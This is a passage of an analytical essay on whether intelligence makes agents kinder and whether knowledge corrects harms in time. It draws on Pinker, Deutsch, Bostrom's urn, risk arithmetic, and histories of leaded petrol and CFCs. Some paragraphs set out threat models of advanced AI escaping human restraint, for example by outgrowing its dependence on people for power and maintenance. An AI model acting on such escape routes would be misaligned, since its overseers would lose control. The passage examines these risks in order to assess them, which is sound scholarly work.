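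It is hard to say how much of the decline reason explains. Murder rates in much of Europe had fallen a long way before IQ tests existed, and Pinker also credits trade and stronger states. In an interview for Quillette's *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, he named two forces that push against tribalism: the awkwardness of insisting, face to face, that some lives matter more than others, and the way trade, climate and crime increasingly tie people's fates together. Only the first is an example of Singer's escalator, since the second would also move a completely selfish reasoner.

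War has also worsened since 2012, when Singer wrote that the fall in war deaths had become steeper over the previous 20 years. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports that the number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts 65 active conflicts in 35 countries, also a record. WNYC's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* reports that about 244,600 people died in 2025, the most since 1994, while Rustad puts the total above 255,000. Either figure is about 3 deaths per 100,000 people, far below the rates of the Second World War, so the long decline that Pinker described may well still hold. But people have not become much less intelligent since 2012, so something other than reasoning ability evidently has a large effect on how much war there is.

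### Reasoning in defence of one's own side

Singer's escalator works only if people follow an argument even when they dislike its conclusion. Psychologists call the tendency to favour one's own side when weighing evidence "myside bias". In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed the research and found that the size of the bias had very little to do with intelligence.

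In one of the experiments behind this conclusion, American students read about a car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about 51% thought Germany should ban it when it was a Ford. Students with higher test scores favoured their own country just as much as the others did.

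*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which Dan Kahan and colleagues first circulated in 2013, suggested that ability makes partisanship worse. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of numbers that was easy to misread. For some, the table showed whether a skin cream cured a rash, and people who were good with numbers did better. For others, the same numbers showed whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns had reduced crime. This second group did better when the right answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among those who were poor with numbers and 45 among those who were good with them. The gap may have been larger among people who were good with numbers because they used their skill mainly when the obvious answer was unwelcome.

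This result has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tested the idea in a large probability sample of Americans in 2023 and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. On present evidence, intelligence doesn't make partisans more biased, but it doesn't make them much less biased either. The managers of the leaking chemical works could be very clever and still sincerely believe that the poison came from somewhere else.

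In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested whether thinking about morality improves conduct, even if cleverness alone does not. They compared American ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other fields, on matters such as voting, answering students' emails, giving to charity and keeping in touch with their mothers. The ethicists behaved no better overall. About 60% of them thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals, against 19% of professors outside philosophy, yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, which was not detectably lower than the share among the other professors.

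Schönegger and Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019. They again found that ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of issues, although this time ethicists reported eating less meat. All these professors are presumably intelligent, so the studies test moral reflection more than intelligence. But the benevolence claim depends on moral reflection, which is supposed to lead an intelligent agent from knowing more to behaving better.

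A 2020 experiment with students offers some encouraging evidence. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. The share of campus meals that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who had discussed meat and didn't change among the rest. A good argument can therefore change what people do, at least a little and for a while, if they are disposed to care.

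### Skilled people who organised harm

On 20 January 1942, fifteen German officials met in a villa at Wannsee, on the edge of Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight of them had doctorates. The historian Michael Wildt studied the leaders of the Reich Security Main Office, which ran much of the killing, and found that about two-thirds had university degrees and about a third had doctorates.

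Aaronson claims that the academics who became Nazis were mostly second-raters. That may be true of their scholarship, though the physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had both won Nobel Prizes, but it does little to support the benevolence claim. Deporting millions of people across a continent at war took competent lawyers, administrators and railway planners, who didn't need to be geniuses. The regime didn't treat this work as a crime, so a researcher who measured conduct by German court records of the time, as the Swedish studies do by Swedish ones, would have classed the men at Wannsee as law-abiding.

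The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists from good universities. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in organic chemistry, led its production of the nerve gas sarin. The cult killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995, members including a heart surgeon released the gas on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

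Aum wanted to kill far more people than it did, and with more skill it would have been much more dangerous. The sarin it used in Tokyo was impure, and members released it by puncturing plastic bags with umbrella tips. In 1993 the cult had sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, apparently because it had grown a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

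Cases like these show that educated and technically able people can do the worst things humans have done, and that some of those things require such abilities. They can't show that intelligent people are worse than others, because most chemists never poison anyone, and people remember these cases for being so terrible.

### Propensity and capacity

The Swedish studies measure how *often* people do harm. To know how much harm to expect, we also need to know how much each of them could do:

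expected harm = propensity to harm × capacity for harm

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of attempting something terrible in a given year and could hurt 100 people if it did. The expected harm is 0.02 × 100, or 2 people a year. If greater intelligence halves the agent's propensity to 1% but raises its capacity tenfold, to 1,000 people, the expected harm rises fivefold to 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 people a year. Its propensity would have to fall to a tenth of the original, or 0.2%, to keep the expected harm at 2 people a year.

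In the comparison between Swedish brothers, an extra standard deviation of intelligence was associated with about a one-third lower risk of a conviction for violence. By the same formula, the whole benefit would disappear if the more intelligent offenders each did 50% more harm. This seems unlikely for a fist fight, since intelligence doesn't make people hit much harder, but it is much more plausible for fraud or making nerve gas.

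An optimist can fairly answer that people who mean well also become ten times as capable, and that some of them will use their abilities to prevent or repair harm. The formula gives the harm people would do if nobody stopped them, and doesn't account for how much of it others can stop. Still, it means that evidence of better behaviour is evidence of less harm only if capacity has stayed about the same.

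The human capacity to farm animals has grown enormously. Many countries have outlawed cruelties that used to be public entertainment, such as bear-baiting, and far more people now say that animals matter morally. Yet according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughtered more than 80 billion land animals a year in the early 2020s, roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s. Most were chickens. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, estimates that about three-quarters of farmed land animals live on factory farms. Mood and colleagues estimated in 2023 that farmers also kill 78 to 171 billion fish a year.

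Hardly any of the harm in animal farming comes from a wish to hurt animals. Breeders, vets, nutritionists and engineers used their intelligence to make meat cheap, and succeeded. People who think animal suffering doesn't count will see no harm to correct, but anyone who gives it even slight weight has to multiply that weight by the tens of billions of animals involved.

A hen can't complain to a newspaper, vote or take a company to court, so any remedy depends on people who don't suffer from the problem themselves. Sometimes they act. The European Union's ban on barren battery cages, which took full effect in 2012, is a good example of Singer's widening circle. But by then scientists had understood for decades that hens suffer in such cages, and farmers already knew other ways to keep them. The willingness to act came much later, and in much of the world it is still missing.

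### From individuals to societies

Even if more intelligent individuals always did less harm, we couldn't infer that a more intelligent society would do less harm. A clever young man may keep out of trouble partly because he gets a better job than his neighbours, an advantage that not everyone can have at once. If everyone's intelligence rose by the same amount, the competition for good jobs and the resentment of those who lose might stay much the same.

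A society's worst harms depend on what its institutions order, permit and reward, and on a small number of people with unusual power, rather than on the average citizen. If intelligent people are more likely to vote and obey the law, as the Swedish records suggest, they will tend to make good institutions work better, but bad institutions also need conscientious and capable staff, and the Reich Security Main Office recruited them easily.

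Elinder and Erixson cite cross-country studies in which countries with higher average IQ have less deforestation, while carbon emissions first rise with national IQ and then fall. These comparisons are weak evidence because richer countries have better schools and higher scores, but also more cars and more money for protecting forests. Many of the national IQ averages also come from small or unrepresentative samples.

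### The parity argument

Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of rising living standards, argues in its essay *The AI Debate: Extinction versus Salvation* that anyone who is pessimistic about artificial intelligence should be pessimistic about intelligence in general. Conversely, it argues that if we are entitled to be optimistic about human agency, which it calls "fundamentally a matter of human intelligence", we are entitled to be optimistic about AI. The essay quotes Deutsch, who said that "the problem of AIs is the problem of humans". He accepts that AIs are dangerous, but only to the extent that people are, and he called the idea that they are more dangerous than us racist, a remark the essay takes to be partly a joke.

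The parity argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that knowledge or intelligence is bad in itself. Its critics can also reasonably be expected to explain how machines differ from people. Its weak point is the phrase about human agency. If people have done more good than harm because they are intelligent, that gives some reason to expect the same of intelligent machines. If they have done so because they are intelligent *and* live under conditions that restrain them, the argument works only for machines under similar conditions.

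Pinker, who is very optimistic about human progress, repeated to Quillette that our desire to dominate comes from natural selection, not from intelligence itself. But by the same reasoning, an intelligent machine might lack our virtues as well as our vices, so the human record alone can't support optimism or pessimism about AI.

People are restrained partly by having similar abilities. Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that the weakest man can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others. No tyrant is so much cleverer than his subjects that they can't plot against him or attack him while he sleeps. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that even differences within the human range can affect how people treat each other. When players of the prisoner's dilemma learned each other's test scores, cooperation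 fell, because the more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. In another game, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best. An AI far more capable than any person would create a much wider gap. The nearest precedent for a gap of that size is our relationship with other animals, such as chickens, whose abilities are too far below ours to restrain us.

People also depend on each other. The students at Warwick cooperated when they expected to need the same partner again, and even a selfish employer needs workers. A commenter on the Human Progress essay thought, like Pinker, that machines' need for electricity and maintenance would protect us from AI too. Today's machines need us for this work, but they will stop needing us once they can run the power stations and repair themselves, and many companies are trying to automate such work. A machine might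 also need only some people, as a tyrant needs his guards, and that kind of dependence has done little to protect everyone else.

Most people also feel some distress when they see another person in pain, and some shame when they are caught doing wrong. Moral education relies on these feelings. Language models may have acquired something that serves the same purpose, but fluent talk about pity is poor evidence that they have. Among humans, people with psychopathic personalities most clearly lack such feelings. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies suggesting that the usual pattern may be reversed in this group, with more intelligent people being more violent.

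## Whether growing knowledge can correct every mistake

Intelligence might correct the harms it causes without making anyone kinder, as it did when outsiders traced the poison to the chemical works. The best defence of this claim draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's twentieth-century theory of how knowledge grows, which Deutsch later turned into a general case for optimism.

### Popper and Deutsch on error

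Popper rejected the traditional view of knowledge as justified true belief. He thought that no theory is ever justified, since any number of past sunrises is logically consistent with the sun failing to rise tomorrow. As Deutsch explained to the podcaster Joe Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, Popper concluded that theories are always conjectures and that thinking about them is always criticism. Anyone may propose a conjecture, and others look for flaws in it and drop it if a criticism succeeds. Popper liked to say that we can let our theories die in our place, since a scientist can discard a wrong idea without dying of it, unlike an animal that is wrong about a predator.

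Popper applied the same thinking to politics. He cared less about who should rule than about how to remove bad rulers without violence, and he preferred small reforms to grand plans because people can notice and undo a small mistake. Deutsch credits such "traditions of criticism" with the exponential progress since the Enlightenment.

Deutsch himself goes much further. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he states a principle of optimism: "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." He reasons that if the laws of physics permit something, only not knowing how can stop us from doing it. A sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics forbids making that person healthy, so he argues that there must be a cure. He says the same of ageing. If he is right, any harm technology causes can in principle be remedied, and a pessimist can't refute him by listing unsolved problems.

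But people may not solve a solvable problem before it does its damage. In *The Bright Side*, an extract from the book, Deutsch calls optimism a way of explaining failure, not of prophesying success. He writes that when we try to improve things and fail, it is always because "we did not know enough, in time". He adds that for any evil, either there is a way to eliminate it in a given time with the available resources, or the laws of physics forbid doing so. These claims are compatible with expecting a catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike tomorrow, that we won't learn how to prevent in time.

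He also allows one exception to his claim about disease, which is that some brain damage may be incurable because it has destroyed the knowledge that made up the patient's personality. A civilisation also consists largely of what its people know, and extinction would destroy all of that knowledge.

Deutsch retells an old story about a prisoner condemned to death by a tyrannical king. The prisoner wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's favourite horse to talk. He tells a fellow prisoner that a lot can happen in a year: he might die, the king might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch adds that the prisoner might also escape, learn a convincing conjuring trick or persuade the king to repeal the law. Only one of these has to work. With 20 independent ways out, each with a 5% chance of success, he would have about a 64% chance of surviving, but only because he first won the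 year's reprieve.

The principle is also nearly true by definition. Suppose a town has the design for a water filter but won't pay for it. Deutsch can say that the filter's supporters didn't know how to persuade the council, and he can describe any other failure as ignorance in the same way. The principle may still be good advice, because people who think a problem is soluble are more likely to work on it, but it is not much use as a forecast.

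### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We haven't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care or wisdom, and we can't put a ball back once we've drawn it.

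Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea, and he couldn't have persuaded them to keep quiet without telling them why. A government could have closed physics departments or confiscated batteries, but Bostrom thinks many cities would still have been destroyed by extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

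The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, which is roughly the world as it is now, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Survivors could learn from a disaster of that size, so Deutsch could accept the hypothesis in this form. Bostrom also defines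 a version about existential catastrophe, which would leave nobody able to put things right.

He describes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1:** Destruction becomes too easy, as with the glass and the battery. It needn't be very easy if a single success is bad enough. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a germ that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.
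- **Type 2a:** Powerful actors gain by using a terrible weapon. In the Cold War, missile submarines helped to assure each side that it could retaliate, so neither could safely strike first. An easy way to track submarines might have led to war out of mutual fear.
- **Type 2b:** A great many people each do slight damage. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the world by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.
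- **Type 0:** People discover something with a hidden danger and go ahead in good faith. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb test would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. During the war, other scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately *they* were right.

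More knowledge would help most with Type 0 cases, where nobody detects the danger beforehand. Type 2 cases are harder for an optimist, because everyone may understand the danger, and even the remedy, and still have good selfish reasons to carry on.

Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not think it implies doom, since much stronger policing and global governance might stabilise a vulnerable world. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance. A world government with the surveillance powers Bostrom discusses could make a mistake that nobody was in a position to criticise, the kind Popper worried about most.

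### Whether good discoveries remove bad ones

Deutsch replies that the urn's contents change as we draw from it, because each good discovery removes some of the bad ones. For example, a virus that would have devastated the world of 1900 might be only a nuisance to a society that can design a vaccine in days and clean the air in its buildings.

This is a good reply to the simplest version of the urn, in which the balls never change colour and anyone who keeps drawing must eventually draw a black one. Bostrom partly allows for it by saying that vulnerabilities can open and close, and that one closes when people can affordably prevent the damage. But he adds that some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, may have no adequate defence.

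Good discoveries can also make catastrophic technologies possible. Deutsch's motto, which Pinker often quotes, is that problems are inevitable, problems are solvable, and solutions create new problems that we must solve in turn. Deutsch likes to point out that nobody in 1900 could have guessed that uranium would be used to generate electricity. The same knowledge of the atom also led to the bombing of Hiroshima, which was just as hard to foresee. If the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, we can't predict that remedies will come before the dangers they address.

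Some dangers can even return after they have been brought under control. After vaccination eradicated smallpox, countries stopped vaccinating the public, so most people alive today would have little protection if somebody released the virus.

Suppose the first draw has a 1% chance of being black, and each white ball reduces the chance on the next draw by a hundredth of its current value. The chance of never drawing a black ball is then about 37%. If each white ball reduces it by a tenth instead, the chance of never drawing a black ball is about 90%. If white balls remove dangers only as fast as they add them, the chance on each draw stays at 1% and a black ball is certain eventually. So Deutsch could be right that good discoveries remove bad ones, but we would still be unsafe if they did so too slowly.

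Deutsch's own account of nuclear weapons includes a time limit. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he said that having these weapons gives Enlightenment countries "decades of leeway" to suppress hostile states. He also said that the weapons get cheaper relative to national wealth, and that we are doomed if we don't eventually solve the problem of bad actors, a view Bostrom would probably share.

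### How a small yearly risk adds up

The same reasoning applies to years. If the risk of an existential catastrophe stays at 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000.

For small risks, we can get nearly the same answer by adding up the yearly risks and using the formula

chance of survival = e^(−total risk)

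where e is about 2.718. Over 1,000 years the total is 1,000 × 0.001, or 1, and e^(−1) is about 0.37.

Now suppose the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century. The first century contributes 0.1 to the total, the second 0.05, the third 0.025, and so on. The sum never exceeds 0.2, so the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. A civilisation can therefore last without ever becoming perfectly safe, provided its total risk is finite.

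Half of that total comes in the first century, so the chance of survival depends heavily on when the decline begins. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.1% for 500 years before it began to halve, the total would be 0.6 and the chance of surviving indefinitely would fall to about 55%.

Civilisation could get safer every year and still be certain to end if the risk falls too slowly. Suppose the annual risk falls to half its starting value after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then about 79%. But the cumulative risk keeps growing, so the chance of surviving a million years is about 40%, and over longer periods it approaches zero.

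Deutsch objects to putting probabilities on such dangers. Once someone admits to even a one-in-a-million chance of doom, he told Walker, the other side will say that the chance is far too high and demand that we avoid it at any cost. He thinks the real probability is unknowable because it depends on knowledge that people haven't created yet. He has a point about the figure of 0.1%, which is only an illustration, but the calculation doesn't depend on knowing the true figure. It shows that civilisation can last only if the danger shrinks quickly enough for its total over time to stay finite.

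### When faster growth lowers the total risk

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, that if time spent in danger adds to the total risk, perhaps we should hurry through it. He thought we might be in what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would then raise the risk at first but improve our chances in the long run. He also found that if a larger economy brings too much extra danger and safety research runs into diminishing returns too soon, nothing can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

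Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the model. In the simplest version, the yearly risk depends only on the current level of technology. They call this state risk. The total risk at each level is the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years we stay there. Suppose a dangerous stretch lasts 100 years and carries a risk of 0.1% a year. The total is 0.1, which means about a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. If we move twice as fast, the stretch lasts 50 years and the chance falls to about 4.9%. If we stop halfway, the yearly risk never ends and catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

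That last result matters to anyone who thinks halting technological development is the cautious option, because a world that froze its technology today would still have nuclear weapons.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce risk. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so the planner spends more on safety. The yearly risk may rise and then fall, as pollution sometimes does when countries get richer, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the intuition that a sufficiently rich society would spend far more on safety, and that we want to become that society quickly because every year of waiting is dangerous.

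This depends on safety policy keeping up with technology. In slides for an economics conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give a counterexample in which policy improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast technology grows. The yearly risk is the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where *t* is time. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total risk over all time is 2, and there is about a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total is infinite and permanent survival is impossible. Parliaments, courts and treaty negotiations seem to work at least partly on fixed schedules, so the counterexample is relevant to real policy.

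The model also distinguishes state risk from transition risk, which comes from developing something new, such as running a dangerous experiment in a virus laboratory or switching on an AI that nobody understands yet. If nobody develops anything, there is no transition risk. Whether faster development raises the total transition risk depends on how much it raises the yearly risk. Suppose all the risk in the earlier example of 100 dangerous years is transition risk. If doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk, 50 years at 0.2% gives the same total as before, 0.1. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because people run several experiments at once and have no time to learn from each, 50 years at 0.4% gives a total of 0.2, and the chance of catastrophe rises from about 9.5% to 18%.

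2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the model, concludes that time becomes dangerous as soon as any risk exists. That is true of state risk, but according to the passage it quotes from the paper, faster growth raises transition risk when risk rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments. Both kinds of risk probably exist, so some growth is safer than none, but too much may be worse than a moderate amount. The latest version of the paper, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".

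They argue that someone who wants only to minimise total risk should prefer faster AI development if three things are true: AI speeds up technology across the board, the danger is mostly state risk or rises little more than in proportion to speed, and policymakers strike the best balance between consumption and safety. This conclusion doesn't cover how strictly to regulate the *use* of AI, or whether to slow particular kinds of AI development.

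I would expect most readers to balk at the third assumption.

One objection in a forum discussion of the original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is that fear of conquest by rivals can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. This is Bostrom's Type 2a problem, and a model with a single wise planner leaves it out. According to a summary of another critique, the paper's 2020 version ties danger to consumption, but the worst risks plausibly come from technology itself, so a richer society's willingness to consume less might not reduce them.

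Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to AI laboratories. Slowing down adds months of state risk and, in Gan's model, leaves transition risk unchanged, so a delay helps only if safety research during that time improves protection. In one scenario, safety knowledge has to cut the danger from the final model about 57-fold to meet a monthly risk limit, which would take at least 17 months even if the laboratory put all its computing power into safety. The scenario uses forecasters' judgments. Whether knowledge grows "in time", in Deutsch's phrase, depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which Gan stresses nobody has measured.

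### Useful knowledge and dangerous knowledge

Slowing only the dangerous technologies would avoid much of this trouble, if people could tell which ones were dangerous. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, doubted that they could. He argued that the techniques that create the dangers are themselves useful, or closely related to useful ones, and that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". His essay was mainly about nuclear weapons and control of the climate, but he meant the argument to be general.

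He thought the crisis came from the speed and scale of progress. Earlier societies had absorbed new technology by spreading over a larger area, but its effects now spanned the Earth, leaving no room to expand. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He expected a long series of small, correct decisions rather than a general solution, and he took some hope from humanity having come through similar tests before.

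The physicist Michael Nielsen takes up von Neumann's argument in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). Nielsen had worked on AI and came to doubt whether he should be doing science at all. He worries that people will discover "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. But anyone who hadn't studied nuclear physics would have found it absurd that two lumps of metal, each small enough to carry, can destroy a city if someone brings them together in the right way.

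Nielsen thinks that people will probably find such recipes if discovery continues under our present institutions, and that superintelligent AI would help them do so sooner. An AI that obeyed its user perfectly would not remove this danger, since the user might be a cult like Aum Shinrikyo. Nielsen thinks the main question is how much power the system confers, regardless of who controls it.

Nielsen admits that he can't prove any of this, and gives three reasons why proof is hard to get. If we can describe a route to disaster in detail, it didn't take a superhuman intelligence to find it. A convincing warning would lead people to prevent the disaster. And anyone who knows a detailed route has good reason not to publish it. These points are fair, but they would also apply if no such routes existed, so they explain the lack of evidence without making up for it. Nielsen agrees that it is reasonable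 to ask for more than intuition. Szilard and Albert Einstein brought President Roosevelt a specific argument about which materials would undergo fission and why.

Nielsen's view of separation is less absolute than von Neumann's. Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on its surroundings, since a germ that is deadly to one population may be harmless to one with immunity. It also depends on the order of invention, such as whether a missile shield comes before or after the missiles. Even if people can't separate useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge, they may still be able to develop the defence first. That wouldn't work for what he calls dominant recipes, which are extremely hard to defend against whatever else people have invented. The only protection against those might be to avoid the research that leads to them.

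Even committed optimists make some allowance for this. When Walker asked whether it could ever be right to halt a technology, Pinker suggested research that makes viruses more virulent as a candidate. Deutsch agreed that there might be a case for a moratorium in some circumstances, but said that the bad actors wouldn't obey it.

### The doomed climber

Popper and von Neumann both trusted small steps, because we can survive small mistakes and learn from them. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, uses a similar thought to argue that safety measures can make things worse. In its example, a rock climber is certain to fall. She is 4 feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so anyone who gives it to her turns a fall that would break a few bones into one that kills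 her.

They apply this to AI in four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

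It follows that we shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask which premise their readers would give up. They don't apply the argument to every precaution, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't help it become more dangerous.

Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety gets harder to achieve because it requires ever more precision, while causing damage requires none. If AI also does the safety work, they expect the balance between protection and danger to fluctuate, and even a brief lapse in protection could be disastrous.

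According to the survival arithmetic, failure is certain only if the total risk, summed over all future years, is infinite. If fallible people and devices keep the yearly risk from ever falling below some minimum, failure is certain eventually. But if the risk stayed at a minimum of one in a million a year, failure would take nearly 700,000 years to become more likely than not, and few people would refuse the climber her chalk because of a risk that low.

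Another reply is to limit the damage from failures, as nets and cushions would for a falling climber, so that a later failure needn't be worse than an earlier one. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral drug against a known threat. They doubt that such measures could cope with the worst cases, because harm can be much easier to cause than to undo, and nobody can bring back the dead. But they concede that some measures both make failure less likely and limit its damage. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down.

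Cappelen and colleagues discuss a more damaging objection, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack will then be the much bigger one on the town. They agree, but answer that nobody can be as sure of an AI catastrophe as we are of the later attacks, and that AI which seems safe may attract more money and bring the catastrophe forward. Both answers may be correct, but the example still shows that minimising the size of the first failure is the wrong goal. In the argument's second premise, that size serves as a guide to how badly everything will go.

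Someone who shares Popper's outlook would say that people learn from their falls. Cappelen and colleagues consider a version of this objection in which worse falls teach more, as a broken ankle might change a climber's habits when a scraped knee would not. They reply that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. But this assumes that the climber learns nothing between attempts, which the objection denies. Their own advice also depends on learning. Refusing the chalk helps the climber if an early fall persuades her to give up or climb differently, but if she sets off again once she has healed, she will eventually fall from the height that refusing the chalk was meant to keep her from.

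## How past technological harms were corrected, and by whom

We can partly judge from history whether people learn from technological harm in time. Leaded petrol, the ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs, fossil fuels and nuclear weapons are demanding test cases because each caused or threatened global damage, and very intelligent people worked both for and against each of them.

### Leaded petrol

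In 1921 Thomas Midgley Jr., an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, a fault that wastes power and damages the engine. The first warning came in October 1922, when William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, told his superiors that lead from exhausts might seriously threaten public health. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after handling the additive. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research, and the industry ended up funding most of it.

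Independent evidence took another 40 years to appear. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* dates the first clinical studies of lead's toxic effects to 1969. In the 1970s, Herbert Needleman linked the lead in children's baby teeth to poorer performance at school.

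Leaded petrol was phased out partly by accident. To meet American smog limits, carmakers fitted catalytic converters from 1975, and these needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins the catalyst. Campaigners also went to court to make the Environmental Protection Agency limit lead to protect health, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the limits against the industry's challenge. Japan was the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, in 1986. The UN began a worldwide campaign in 2002, and Algeria, the last country to sell the fuel for cars, used up its supply in July 2021. The UN expected the end of leaded petrol to prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths (Kannampilly, 2021, *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*).

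By then cars had emitted more than nine million tonnes of lead. Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, conclude that in the 1970s and 1980s at least half the world's people had blood lead levels that would warrant action by today's standards. Much of the lead from cars is still in the soil, and lead left over from petrol makes up 30% to 40% of the lead in London's airborne particles. Batteries, paint and coal add more. Chen and colleagues estimate that children's exposure to lead today costs over $3.4 trillion a year.

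Estimates of deaths from lead exposure vary widely. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2022) report in *Trends in global burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure* that deaths rose from 0.53 million in 1990 to 0.90 million in 2019, although the world's population also grew and aged. Two World Bank economists, counting heart disease differently, put the 2019 figure at 5.5 million.

Leaded gasoline had an alternative almost from the start, since Midgley's own team knew that ethanol also prevented knocking. But the willingness to act was missing for half a century, and the correction came too late for anyone whose brain had developed in the meantime.

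### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also helped invent CFCs in 1928, as a safer replacement for refrigerator gases that were poisonous or flammable and sometimes killed people at home. When the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs throughout the Atlantic air in the early 1970s, he and his colleagues wrote that the chemicals posed no conceivable hazard. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine that would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light.

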